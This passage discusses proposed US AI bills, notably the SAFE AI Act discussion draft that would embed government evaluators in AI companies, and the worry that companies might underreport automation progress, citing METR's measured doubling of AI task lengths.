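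Chan and colleagues worry that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest that outside organizations collect the data. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have models tested and block dangerous ones. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would go further than Chan and colleagues' suggestion by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, where METR and a few other groups now work by invitation.

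Under the draft, a company could not refuse to renew a government evaluator's access after an unwelcome report. But the draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which would strengthen the motive to report slow progress. Evaluators would need to take their data directly from code, payroll and computing records, because employees answering a survey would know that a high number might slow the company down.

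Most of the draft's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. At the rate METR measured in November, the length of tasks AI can complete would double five times before then.
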